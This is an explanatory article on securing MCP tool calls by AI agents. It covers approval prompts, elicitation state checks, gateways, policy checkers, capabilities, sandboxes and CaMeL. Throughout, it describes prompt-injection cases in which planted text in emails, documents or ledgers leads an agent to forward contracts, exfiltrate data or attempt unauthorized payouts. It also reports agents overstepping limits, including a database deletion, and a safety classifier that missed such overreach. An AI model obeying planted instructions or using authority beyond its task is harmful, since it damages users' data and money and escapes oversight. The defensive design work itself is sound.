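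The classifier is an outside check on the model that acts, but it is also a model making a judgment. In Anthropic's March tests, it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review such changes themselves. But careful review is rare. In the August experiment, the human testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

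The remaining option is to drop most of the prompts and put the agent in a sandbox, where a mistake can't spread. In Salerno's survey, 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Sandboxes suit work on local files, where the user can inspect the result before it leaves the sandbox. They help much less with the tools that people connect through MCP, many of which are meant to act on something outside the sandbox. Ou points out that emails, payments and calls to other companies' services have to reach their real destinations. Someone or something still has to decide whether to allow those actions before they happen.

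### An approval card that doesn't hold the call

All of these designs rely on the host to hold the call while the user decides. An approval prompt can look the same without holding the call. FastMCP's *Approval* describes one such prompt, which developers can add with one line of code to MCP servers built with the FastMCP framework. The server gains a tool named `request_approval`, which the model calls before doing something significant. The user sees a card with Approve and Reject buttons. Clicking either button adds a message to the conversation, worded as if the user had typed it, and the tool's description includes an instruction for the model to wait for that message.

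The approval card does not pause the conversation, and it is not connected to the tool that does the work. If a file server offered both `request_approval` and `delete_files`, the model could call the second without calling the first, or before the user had answered. The rule therefore still depends on the model following instructions. The model also writes the card's summary and can change its heading and button labels, so the user is approving the model's description of the action.

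FastMCP's documentation calls the feature "an advisory gate, not an enforcement mechanism" and tells developers who need hard enforcement to write the approval logic into the server's own tools. A user can't tell from the card that it is only advisory, and would probably assume it stops the call.

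## Checking each call in the server or gateway

FastMCP's advice to write approval into the server's own tools follows an old security principle that the system carrying out an action should decide whether to allow it. For example, when an application sends a command to delete a table, the database checks the sending account's permissions and refuses if the account has no right to delete tables. The check applies to every application that connects, including badly written ones.

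OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, applies the same principle in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It tells developers to check permissions in the systems that tools act on, and not to let a language model decide what is allowed. For example, an agent that recommends products may need to read the product table but not change it, and the database can enforce that limit. For actions that need a person's consent, OWASP suggests building the approval step into the tool, so a tool for posting to social media would contain the code that asks the user.

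In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, argues that instructions in a prompt help shape what an agent does, but that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Silverlock wants rules enforced in the network and in the harness, the software that passes on the agent's tool calls. MCP's authorization rules don't specify who may use which tool with which arguments, so the harness or the tool server has to enforce that. The harness is often part of the host, so Cloudflare's position allows checks there, but it requires that calls pass through the check and that the check refuse anything the policy doesn't name.

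Many advocates of this position sell products that do the checking. Wang's employer sells a gateway, and Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) announces a feature of the company's own agent software. Uchibeke, who complains in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) that agents "have passwords but no permission slips", works for APort Technologies. OWASP is more independent, but it too has industry sponsors, and its new ones in September included F5 and WitnessAI (OWASP, 2026). These commercial ties are a reason to be careful with vendors' claims about how well their products work, but they don't count against the principle, which is much older than the products.

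### Holding a deletion until the user answers

A server can easily refuse a call, but asking a person first is harder because the server has to stop partway, get an answer through the host and then continue. Before July 2026, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server did this by sending the client a question while the original call stayed open. This was awkward for services that spread their traffic over many machines, since one machine had to keep the call open until the user answered. The database company Supabase ran its MCP server without sessions and couldn't easily ask users anything. In the MCP project's release post, Supabase's head of product welcomes the new design because the company's tools can now check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

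Under the new design, which Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) specifies, the server ends the first call with a question and the client makes the call again with the answer. For the three old drafts, this works as follows:

1. The client sends the `delete_files` call with the three paths. The request also states that the client supports elicitation.
2. The server's code finds that this tool needs approval. It deletes nothing and returns a question, usually with a piece of saved state called `requestState`. The first call is now over.
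3. The client shows the user the question and which server sent it, with clear ways to decline or cancel.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new ID. It adds the user's answer and an exact copy of the saved state.
5. The server checks both, deletes the files and returns an ordinary result.

The server's reply in the second step could look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
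  "inputRequests": {
    "approve_deletion": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "message": "Delete 3 files? draft-1.txt, draft-2.txt, draft-3.txt",
        "requestedSchema": { "type": "object", "properties": {} }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(text that only the server can interpret)"
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers. "Accept" means the user agreed and submitted the form, "decline" means the user said no, and "cancel" means the user closed the question without choosing. Only "accept" should allow the deletion. The version of this example in Körbächer's *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) also has a yes-or-no field named `confirmed`. A server that uses such a field must also check its value, because a user can submit the form with the answer "no".

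An advantage of ending the first call is that the server doesn't have to do anything to prevent the deletion if the user walks away. The client never repeats the call, so the files stay where they are.

Some clients can't show questions, and the specification forbids servers from sending them any. Körbächer recommends that the server then refuse the call cleanly. AWS's gateway documentation, *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway*, instead suggests falling back on default values or skipping the operation. Skipping a deletion is fine, but a default that lets it proceed would remove the approval requirement for clients that can't ask the user.

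A developer can also add this kind of check to a server that someone else wrote. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* describes a server that offers the other server's tools and contacts that server only after the user accepts. It treats a timeout, a lost connection or a client that can't ask the user as a refusal. It also tells the model that the user declined, so the model doesn't try again.

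### What the server must check when the state comes back

The client holds the saved state for a time, and a faulty or malicious client could change it. The specification therefore requires servers to treat the state as if an attacker had written it. If the state affects what the server will allow, the server MUST protect it against changes and reject any state that fails the check. One common method is to attach a code computed from the state with a secret key, so that the code no longer matches if someone without the key alters the state.

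A matching code proves only that the server once issued this state. The specification says that servers SHOULD also put three things inside the protected text and check them on return:

- the signed-in user, so that nobody else can use the state
- a short expiry time
- a fingerprint of the original request, so that state issued for these three drafts doesn't work for other files

Even then, the same state could come back twice within its lifetime. If an operation must happen at most once, the server MUST itself keep a record of whether it has already run. Deleting the same drafts a second time, for example, could remove a new `draft-1.txt` that someone saved in the meantime. Körbächer advises keeping such records only for operations that need them, since they bring back some of the storage that the new design was meant to avoid.

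The user, the expiry time and the fingerprint are only a SHOULD in the 2026 specification, so a server can omit all three and still conform. Support for the specification is therefore weak evidence that a server handles approvals carefully. A gateway may not help either. Amazon's forwards the state without storing it, and AWS relies on the server behind the gateway to validate the state and stop one user from reusing another's.

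The protected state can prove that the server asked about three particular files, but not that a person approved them. The "accept" reply comes from the client, and nothing in it shows that anyone clicked anything. Several of AWS's sample clients accept automatically in code, and Runloop's *Type Alias ElicitationHookSpecificOutput* documents a setting that lets a developer's program accept or decline on its own. Both are reasonable for tests and unattended jobs, but the server receives the same message whether a person or a program accepted.

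### Confirmation fields that the model fills in

Some servers use a simpler method that looks similar. When a client calls a deletion tool through openapi-mcp, a program that offers web services as MCP tools, the server returns a warning that the action is irreversible. According to openapi-mcp's *Safety Features*, the client then has to repeat the call with an extra argument, `__confirmed`, set to true. A database server described in Glama's *confirm_destructive_operation* has a separate confirmation tool with an argument named `user_confirmation`. The tool's description contains an instruction for the model to explain the risks to the user and get approval before using the tool.

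The model writes the arguments of a tool call, so it can send `true` whether or not it has asked the user. The server's code requires a second call but, as with FastMCP's card, relies on the model to ask a person. If planted text led the model to request the deletion, that text is still in its context when it fills in the confirmation.

In an elicitation, by contrast, the client's software puts the answer in a separate part of the message, `inputResponses`. The two look much alike when transmitted, but the model usually doesn't control `inputResponses`.

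Confirmation fields do give a well-meaning model a second chance to notice a mistake. On the server that Glama lists, the confirmation also applies to the stored original operation, so the model can't change the query between warning and execution. cappylab acknowledges in the documentation for its MCP software that the field is the agent's assertion and that a runaway agent could guess it. The software therefore also requires the operator to turn on real execution when starting the server. That helps during testing, but in normal use the operator leaves real execution on, and no person reviews the individual calls. If the host shows the user every confirming call, the user does decide, but the host is then providing the approval and the field adds little.

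### Approval in a separate browser page

The server can also ask the user for approval through a channel that neither the model nor the host controls. *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a tutorial from WorkOS, which sells sign-in services, opens with the example of a user who connected an assistant three hours ago. The assistant's credentials are still valid, and it calls a tool named `delete_environment`. The user authorized the assistant but never agreed to this deletion.

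In WorkOS's design, the server stores a pending request in a database instead of running the call, and returns a link for the model to pass on. The user opens the link in a browser, signs in again, reads exactly what the call would delete, and approves or refuses. The assistant then repeats the call with the ID of the request. Before running it, the server checks that the approval belongs to the same user, covers the same tool and arguments, has not passed its five-minute limit, and has not been used before.

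The model fills in the approval ID, just as it fills in `user_confirmation`, but the ID alone doesn't approve the call. The server uses it to look up a record, which changes to "approved" only when the signed-in user clicks the button.

The separate page adds proof of identity, which ordinary elicitation lacks. WorkOS points out that an elicitation answer comes back through the same client that sent the request, so it does little to protect against stolen credentials or a hijacked session. The separate page protects the user only if the agent cannot control the browser session in which the user signs in.

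MCP's standard way to send a user to such a page is called URL mode. The host shows the full address and asks for consent, then opens the page so that neither the host nor the model can see its contents. An "accept" response means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server has to check separately whether the user finished there, and it MUST verify that the person who opened the page is the one whose agent made the request. Otherwise, someone could send the link to a colleague and have the colleague's sign-in count as their own.

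An older internet standard lets a server require a fresh sign-in through the client, without a separate link. WorkOS found it impractical for now because few MCP clients support it. Other clients pass the model a generic error instead of asking the user to sign in, and the model "will then apologize and try something else".

WorkOS offers a tutorial, not a study, so there is no evidence yet that people read these pages more carefully than prompts in the host. Signing in again probably makes people pause, at least the first few times, but it is too slow to be practical for routine work. WorkOS would reserve it for actions that destroy data, move money, change who has access or reach customers.

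### What one approval covers

WorkOS considers matching the approval to the call's arguments the most important of its conditions, and the one developers tend to skip. Without it, a user could approve deleting a test environment and the server could accept that approval for the production environment. The server therefore computes a fingerprint of the arguments when it creates the request, and again before it runs the call. Silverlock recommends the same thing more generally, saying that software should build the complete request, including the recipient and anything else that affects its scope, have exactly that request authorized, and then execute it unchanged.

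Not every product ties approvals to arguments. TrueFoundry's gateway, as Wang describes it, can hold a call and notify an approver, who may be someone other than the user. The approver can allow one execution or a period of time. Approvers should treat an approval for a period as a temporary permission, because it covers one requester, one server and one tool, whatever the arguments. If a manager allows an agent to use `delete_files` for an hour after seeing a request to delete three old drafts, the agent can delete other files twenty minutes later without review. Wang acknowledges this and recommends single approvals for irreversible actions.

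A refusal in this gateway covers only the pending request, so the agent may ask again. Wang argues that a lasting ban should be a deliberate decision in the access rules. While a call awaits approval, the gateway returns a successful result with a note that approval is pending. A host that doesn't recognize this note may not wait properly. The gateway still holds the call, but the model could tell the user that the files are gone when they aren't.

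Approvers also make mistakes, and a server can leave time to correct them by delaying a deletion, as the hosting company Railway does.

### Checking the values without asking anyone

Most calls shouldn't need a person's approval. In *Securing MCP* (April 2026), Microsoft says that a check before each call should determine whether the agent may use that tool, with those arguments, at that time. MCP has no built-in point for this check, so Microsoft released a free toolkit that compares each call with written rules. In the company's internal tests, a typical check took less than a millisecond, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

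In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three popular packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed before running it.

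| Package | What limits a call by default | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool must exist, and the arguments usually have to have the right form | A mandatory check on the values |
| LlamaIndex | The tool must exist | A mandatory check on the values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of permitted actions and the rights of the Stripe key | A check on the amount, customer or payment in each call |

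If a developer gives an agent a refund tool and relies on the defaults, the software sends any correctly formatted refund the model proposes to the payment system without checking whether it is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic describes this as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

The audit's scope is narrow. Mellafe Zuvic read only public code, did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, and reports no specific vulnerability. Developers can add their own checks to all three packages, and LangChain has a component for human approval. The packages' documentation leaves these checks to whoever builds the agent, which is partly unavoidable, since LangChain's developers can't know a particular shop's refund limit. But the packages could reasonably provide a standard place for such a check, with refusal as the default. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*,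 which OWASP took over in 2026, is meant to standardize such places across agent platforms.

Mellafe Zuvic also built a check of this kind, ScopeGate. It contains no language model and puts each call through five stages. Suppose an online shop's support agent is helping a customer whose $40 lamp arrived broken. The model calls `issue_refund`, specifying the payment for the lamp and an amount of $40. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to $100, and only on the signed-in customer's own payments.

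| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | The lamp refund | A call that would stop here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | `issue_refund` is on the list | A tool that nobody added to the policy |
| Authorization | Restricted arguments have permitted values | The payment is the customer's own | A refund on another customer's payment |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a proper number from zero to the limit | 0 ≤ 40 ≤ 100 | A refund of $400 |
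| Idempotency | The shop's software has supplied a key that identifies this refund | The key is there | A refund with no key |
| Default deny | Every stage has passed without an error | The refund goes ahead | Any call on which the check itself fails |

The key in the fourth stage lets a payment system recognize a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate only checks that the key is present, so the payment system still has to detect repeated requests.

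The policy must not come from the model, even indirectly. In this example, the list of the customer's payments has to come from the shop's order records. If it came from the model's summary of an email, text planted in the email could add a payment to the list, and the check would approve the call it was supposed to stop.

Even when all five checks work correctly, they can't establish whether the lamp was really broken. They would also allow a mistaken refund of $90, unless the shop had thought in advance to limit each refund to what the customer paid.

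Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate against a simulated payment system. LangChain's defaults allowed a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account, but ScopeGate refused it. ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a set written to get past it. The same set had exposed a bug in an earlier version, whose money check didn't verify that the amount was a proper number. In a further test, a language model kept trying for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized requests, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with nine malformed requests and two legitimate ones, which went through. Latam-GPT, a different model built for Latin America, attempted an unauthorized payout in 10 of 10 trials, and ScopeGate refused each one.

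The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because ScopeGate compares values with a list and will refuse any account that isn't on it unless the code has a bug. The tests mainly check for such bugs, and they revealed one. How often ScopeGate would block legitimate work is much less certain. It wrongly refused none of 10 legitimate calls, but even if those were a random sample of ordinary calls, the true rate could be as high as about 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A real shop's policy would also be far more complicated than a list with one approved account. All the tests ran ScopeGate inside the application, not in a gateway.

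Mellafe Zuvic's companion tests suggest that such a check matters most for agents running on cheaper models. When planted text presented a forbidden action as part of the task, 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. The averages are reported without confidence intervals, and some flagship models also did badly. Companies also tend to use cheaper models for high-volume work such as customer support, where an agent reads messages from strangers all day.

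*KAIJU* (2026) proposes a similar check with a graded scale of harm in place of a money limit. A call to tool *t* with arguments *p* by user *u* runs only if all three of these conditions hold:

- *t* ∈ *S*: the tool is on the list of permitted tools.
- *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*): the impact of this particular call is no higher than the limit for the task, *σ*, or the limit for the tool, *c*, whichever is lower.
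- *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow: a separate service clears the call for this user.

Because the impact depends on the arguments, a command-line tool with a limit of 1 can run diagnostic commands but not destructive ones. This is more flexible than banning the tool, but writing *I* is difficult because its code must correctly rate any command the model might produce.

### Rules that remember earlier calls

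ScopeGate and Microsoft's toolkit both evaluate one call at a time. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit can't yet detect a harmful series of calls when each call is allowed individually. A tool server is no better able to detect one, because it can't see calls to other servers.

Cloudflare proposes a rule that Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. Certain events, such as reading confidential data, remove some of what the agent can do for the rest of the task. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. At the start, the agent is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. Once it fetches the report, the harness withholds the contents from the model until every checking point has closed the route to the support desk. One of the ledgers contains planted instructions to send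 the full account history to support. The agent tries to follow them, but the harness blocks the attempt. The network would separately block a direct connection.

The summary could leak data too, so the agent can't write it freely. Software outside the model posts a fixed form that holds only a status and some totals.

This deals with the lethal trifecta more directly than a prompt would, because the agent loses its way of sending data out before it has anything confidential to send. It doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a request looks odd. However, Silverlock describes a design and a worked example, not a trial. Whoever builds it has to decide in advance which data is confidential and which routes each kind of data should close. If the categories are too broad, the agent will lose routes it legitimately needs, and nobody can reopen them during the task, so a person has to authorize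 a new one. All the checking points also have to agree on the current restrictions before the agent receives the data, so the work stops if one fails to respond.

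## Giving the agent only the authority its task needs

Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet takes authority away from an agent partway through a task. A stricter approach is to start the agent with only the authority its task needs. If the file server can reach only the three old drafts, nobody has to write a rule about the payroll or detect bad requests for it.

The idea goes back to the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also advised designers to start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and is soon reported, while a mistake in a list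 of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

Capabilities apply this principle one resource at a time. Each is an unforgeable token that carries rights over a named resource. In *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of their paper, Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design gave each computation a list of the objects it could use and what it could do with each one.

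### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story Hardy tells in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It took place in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory named SYSX and give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler keep a file in SYSX, named STAT, that recorded which language features people used. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

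The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A customer who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds something wrong with each:

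- The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Someone with proper access to SYSX might also want output there.
- It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added.

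The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers granted the license. To find the problem in advance, they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The engineers then added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority now correctly failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides those for files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen ANDs and ORs. Each new permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

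### Access lists and capabilities

Most systems protect a file with a list of the accounts or programs that may use it. Tymshare's engineers could have protected the billing records in BILL by putting the compiler on the access list for STAT but not the one for BILL. But a customer could still have named STAT as the file for the debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics stored there. Hardy warns anyone trying to solve the problem without capabilities that STAT needs protection too.

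In a capability system, the engineers give the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in the directory. The customer supplies a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler uses its own capability to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output.

| | Access list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer supplies | The name of a file | A capability for a file |
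| What decides whether the compiler can write | Whether the compiler is on the file's list | The capability itself, which carries the right to write |
| The customer wants debugging output in STAT | The compiler is on the list, so the output replaces the statistics | The customer has no capability for STAT to supply |
| The compiler records its statistics | It uses the same permission | It uses its own capability for STAT |

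Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, trace the compiler's mistake to ambient authority, which a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone entitled to enter. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without specifying which of its rights it means to use, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

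Requiring programs to choose which authority to use helps, but a program that tries each of its permissions until one works can still be tricked. Miller and colleagues therefore favor systems in which a reference to a resource also carries the right to use it. In such a system, the customer can't refer to BILL without already having access to it.

Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in how rights change over time and in how finely a system can tell programs apart. They object that textbooks often leave out these differences by presenting the two as ways of storing the same table, with programs down the side and resources across the top. In practice, access lists name user accounts, because administrators can keep track of those, whereas capability systems can give every running program its own rights. Local MCP servers usually run under the user's account,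 so an access list gives a file server and a weather server the same rights as the user.

### An agent with a broad credential

Suppose the coding assistant also has a token for the user's entire mailbox and opens a document that a stranger shared. The document contains a planted instruction to forward some contracts that the assistant can access but the stranger can't. If the model follows the instruction, the mail service will forward the contracts because the request is properly formed and the token is valid.

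The assistant is a confused deputy. The stranger corresponds to the customer who typed BILL, and the mailbox token corresponds to the compiler's license. The token is genuine, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help. If it had covered only the folder the task needed, the assistant couldn't have accessed the contracts. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database also had a token whose rights were much too broad.

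The comparison is imperfect, because Hardy's compiler had only two purposes, both fixed in its code, so its programmers could permanently attach the right capability to each. A model decides what to use each tool for as it works, and it bases that decision partly on the stranger's text. If the model has one capability for reading contracts and another for sending email, planted text may lead it to use both. Withholding capabilities from an agent therefore provides most of its protection.

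### Four ways to obtain a reference

Miller and colleagues regard the object-capability model as the true form of the idea, since nearly all working capability systems follow it. In this model, a capability is a reference to an object, and programs interact only by sending messages along references they hold. A program can obtain a reference in four ways. Suppose the host starts a small, separate program to delete the old drafts:

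- Initial conditions: some references exist when the system starts. The host begins with a reference to the project folder.
- Parenthood: whoever creates an object receives the only reference to it. At first, only the host can send messages to the cleanup program.
- Endowment: the creator can give a new object some of its own references. The host gives the cleanup program references to the three drafts.
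- Introduction: an object with references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. If the user later agrees to delete a fourth draft, the host can pass the cleanup program a reference to it.

The cleanup program may read the payroll file's name in a document and repeat it in a request, but neither gives the program a reference to the file. An engineer can therefore trace the program's references to work out the most damage it could do, without predicting what a model will output.

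Approval also works differently in this model. When the user approves the fourth deletion, the host grants access to one more file. In the earlier designs, the server could already delete any of the user's files, and approval only allowed it to use that power once.

### Revocation, delegation and ease of use

Saltzer and Schroeder describe the main objections to capabilities. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* gives the example of Doe, who lets Smith read some data and then realizes that part of it is confidential. Smith has stored a copy of the capability somewhere, and Doe can't disable it. Doe could destroy the original data, but other people may still need it. With an access list, Doe could just remove Smith's name.

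The standard reply is to hand out an indirect capability, a method David Redell described in 1974. Doe gives Smith a reference to a forwarder, a small object that passes Smith's requests on to the data, and keeps a separate reference that can switch the forwarder off. Once Doe switches it off, Smith still has the capability but can no longer use it to reach the data. Miller and colleagues point out that this also cuts off anyone to whom Smith passed the capability. A gateway can do much the same for an agent by keeping the real credential, giving the agent a substitute, and canceling the substitute when the task ends.

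A related objection is that Smith could give copies to other people without Doe's knowledge. Miller and colleagues reply that in an object-capability system, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a reference to. If a group of programs has no references to anything outside the group, they cannot pass their capabilities outside it.

This reply works only if the system keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, and Miller and colleagues accept that the objection is valid for systems that don't. Most credentials that agents use today aren't kept separate in this way. An API key or access token is a string of characters, so a model that has one in its context can copy it into an email. The host or gateway should therefore keep the credential out of the context and attach it after the model has written the call.

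Capabilities also make it hard to find out who has access to something. Doe would have to search the whole system for copies, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought Redell's method gave "only slight help" with this. A company with hundreds of agents will want to know which of them can delete customer records, and an access list shows this directly.

*Descriptor-Based Protection Systems* describes a compromise that uses both access lists and capabilities. The system checks the access list when a program first asks for some data, then gives the program a capability for later requests. Removing a name from the list doesn't affect capabilities already in use unless the system clears them. Hardy was wary of such mixtures, some of which "suffered more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages". For agents, though, the compromise seems reasonable if the capability is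 a token that expires within minutes, because an outdated permission then can't last long.

The hardest objection to answer is that narrow permissions are difficult to use. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to be simple enough that people would routinely apply it correctly. Someone has to decide what each task needs, and a user who asks an assistant to clear out the old drafts hasn't said which files those are. If the assistant keeps stopping to ask for permissions, the user will probably give it access to the whole folder.

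Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Smaller systems benefit their builders more than their users. A better argument for capabilities is that users already select the files they want to work on. When someone drags a file into a chat or picks it in a file dialog, that action can both name the file and grant access to it. This works well for editing one document, but not for a request such as "sort out my inbox", because the user can't select the relevant messages in advance.

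### Sandboxes

Most existing software wasn't designed to use capabilities, but a sandbox can apply a similar limit from the outside. Before a program starts, the operating system or other software restricts which files the program can open, which network addresses it can contact and which other programs it can run. The program still has ambient authority inside the sandbox, but over far fewer things.

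A host can use sandboxes to reduce the need for approval prompts, but the two work differently. An approval prompt lets a person decide each time whether the agent may use a power it has, while a sandbox removes the power, so a careless "yes" can't restore it unless the host lets the user lift the restriction. But a sandbox doesn't distinguish between good and bad actions within its limits. If it contains the whole project folder, the agent can delete `draft-2.txt`, which the editor still needs, without asking anyone. A sandbox can therefore replace approval only where the user could accept the worst the agent could do inside it.

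MCP's Roots feature, which the current version of the protocol deprecates, let a host tell a server which folders to work in, such as the project folder, without enforcing that limit. The specification said servers SHOULD respect these boundaries, but a local server kept all the rights of the account it ran under. If its developer ignored the list or made a mistake when checking a path, the server could open the user's other files. To confine a local server, the user needs a sandbox or an account with fewer rights.

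### A box with one opening

A gateway can't check calls that bypass it, but a sandbox can block them. Brooker's January 2026 blog post *Agent Safety is a Box* combines the two for agents that run in the cloud. Each agent session runs in its own isolated environment, where it can execute code and store data. The environment blocks all network traffic except to the gateway, so every action on the outside world has to go through it. The gateway determines which tools the agent has and applies a policy to each call.

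This largely provides the first property of a reference monitor, that every access must be checked, and it removes the need to predict what the model will do. Brooker considers careful prompting and alignment valuable for getting tasks done but insufficient for safety, because flexibility is the reason people use agents. His example is a policy that allows one refund per order, up to the original price. A company that enforces it can calculate the most it could lose on refunds, whatever text the agent has read.

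The sample policy in the post is looser. It lets one named user issue refunds below 500 and doesn't check the purchase price or earlier refunds. To enforce the full rule, the gateway or refund tool would need access to the shop's order records. The box prevents the agent from avoiding the policy, but someone still has to write a policy that does what the company wants.

Brooker also notes that the tools must not have side effects that an agent could trigger unexpectedly. He thinks cloud services have mostly dealt with this, because their developers assume that clients may be hostile. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services and illustrates the design with the company's products, though the design doesn't require them. He leaves agents that run on a user's own laptop for later. Those are harder to isolate because the user's files, programs and saved logins are all on the same machine.

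### Limits on each call

One sandbox around a whole tool server has to suit every call the server receives, but the right limits depend on the task. For example, publishing a project online is fine unless one of its files contains a secret key. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University propose setting the limits separately for each call. They are also concerned that a tool may do more than its description covers, and give the example of a file-writing tool that also reports usage data over the network.

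Their design has five steps:

1. Before the tool goes into use, analysis software reads its code and produces a summary of its possible effects, such as writing files or contacting the network.
2. The tool's developer wraps these effects in small sandboxes that accept different settings for each call. The analysis confirms that the developer has done this and that the tool's code can't change the settings.
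3. When a client connects, the server sends it the summary.
4. Before each call, the client compares the summary with the policy for that call. It either refuses the call or sends it along with settings such as "write only inside the workspace".
5. The small sandboxes apply those settings while the tool runs.

The analysis and the sandboxes make up for each other's weaknesses. Analysis can show that a tool writes files, but usually not which ones, because the path isn't known until the tool is called. Analysis alone would therefore have to reject many harmless calls. A sandbox can check the path, but only if the developer remembered to include the sandbox, and the analysis detects when it is missing.

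Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three programming scenarios. Each had one version in which the tools did only what the user intended and another in which something went wrong, such as publishing a file containing a secret key.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
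| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis with a sandbox for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three scenarios show how the design works, but not how often it would succeed in daily use. The researchers also supplied the correct policy for each call, and choosing that policy is probably the hardest part in practice. They suggest that another model could write the policies, but the policies would then again depend on a model's judgment.

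The prototype analyzes only tools written in the Rust programming language, whose strict rules make this kind of analysis easier. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, and the analysis would reject more valid calls in those languages. The prototype also limits web access by domain, so it can't let an agent read a social media site but not post there. A full version would need hardware-backed proof that a remote server is running the same code that the software analyzed.

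### Separating the plan from the data

Some tasks require both private data and a way to send messages, so withholding either one isn't an option. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

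1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the material the agent will read. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This quarantined model has no tools and returns only a value, such as an email address.
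4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the final draft to the editor, whose address is in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the plan might look like this:

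```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the editor's address", notes)
draft = read_file("final-draft.txt")
send_email(to=address, attachment=draft)
```

If the notes contain a planted instruction to email the payroll, the plan doesn't change, because the planning model never reads the notes. The instruction could at most make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The policy can then block the email if that address isn't on the list of people who may read the draft. It would also block an email to the right address if nobody had added the editor to the list, so the protection depends on accurate lists.

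A capability in Hardy's sense gives a program access to a file, while CaMeL's capabilities are labels that describe a piece of data. A policy then determines what is allowed based on those labels. Both kinds of capability address the same confusion. CaMeL's interpreter records whose information led to each argument, which Tymshare's compiler could not do.

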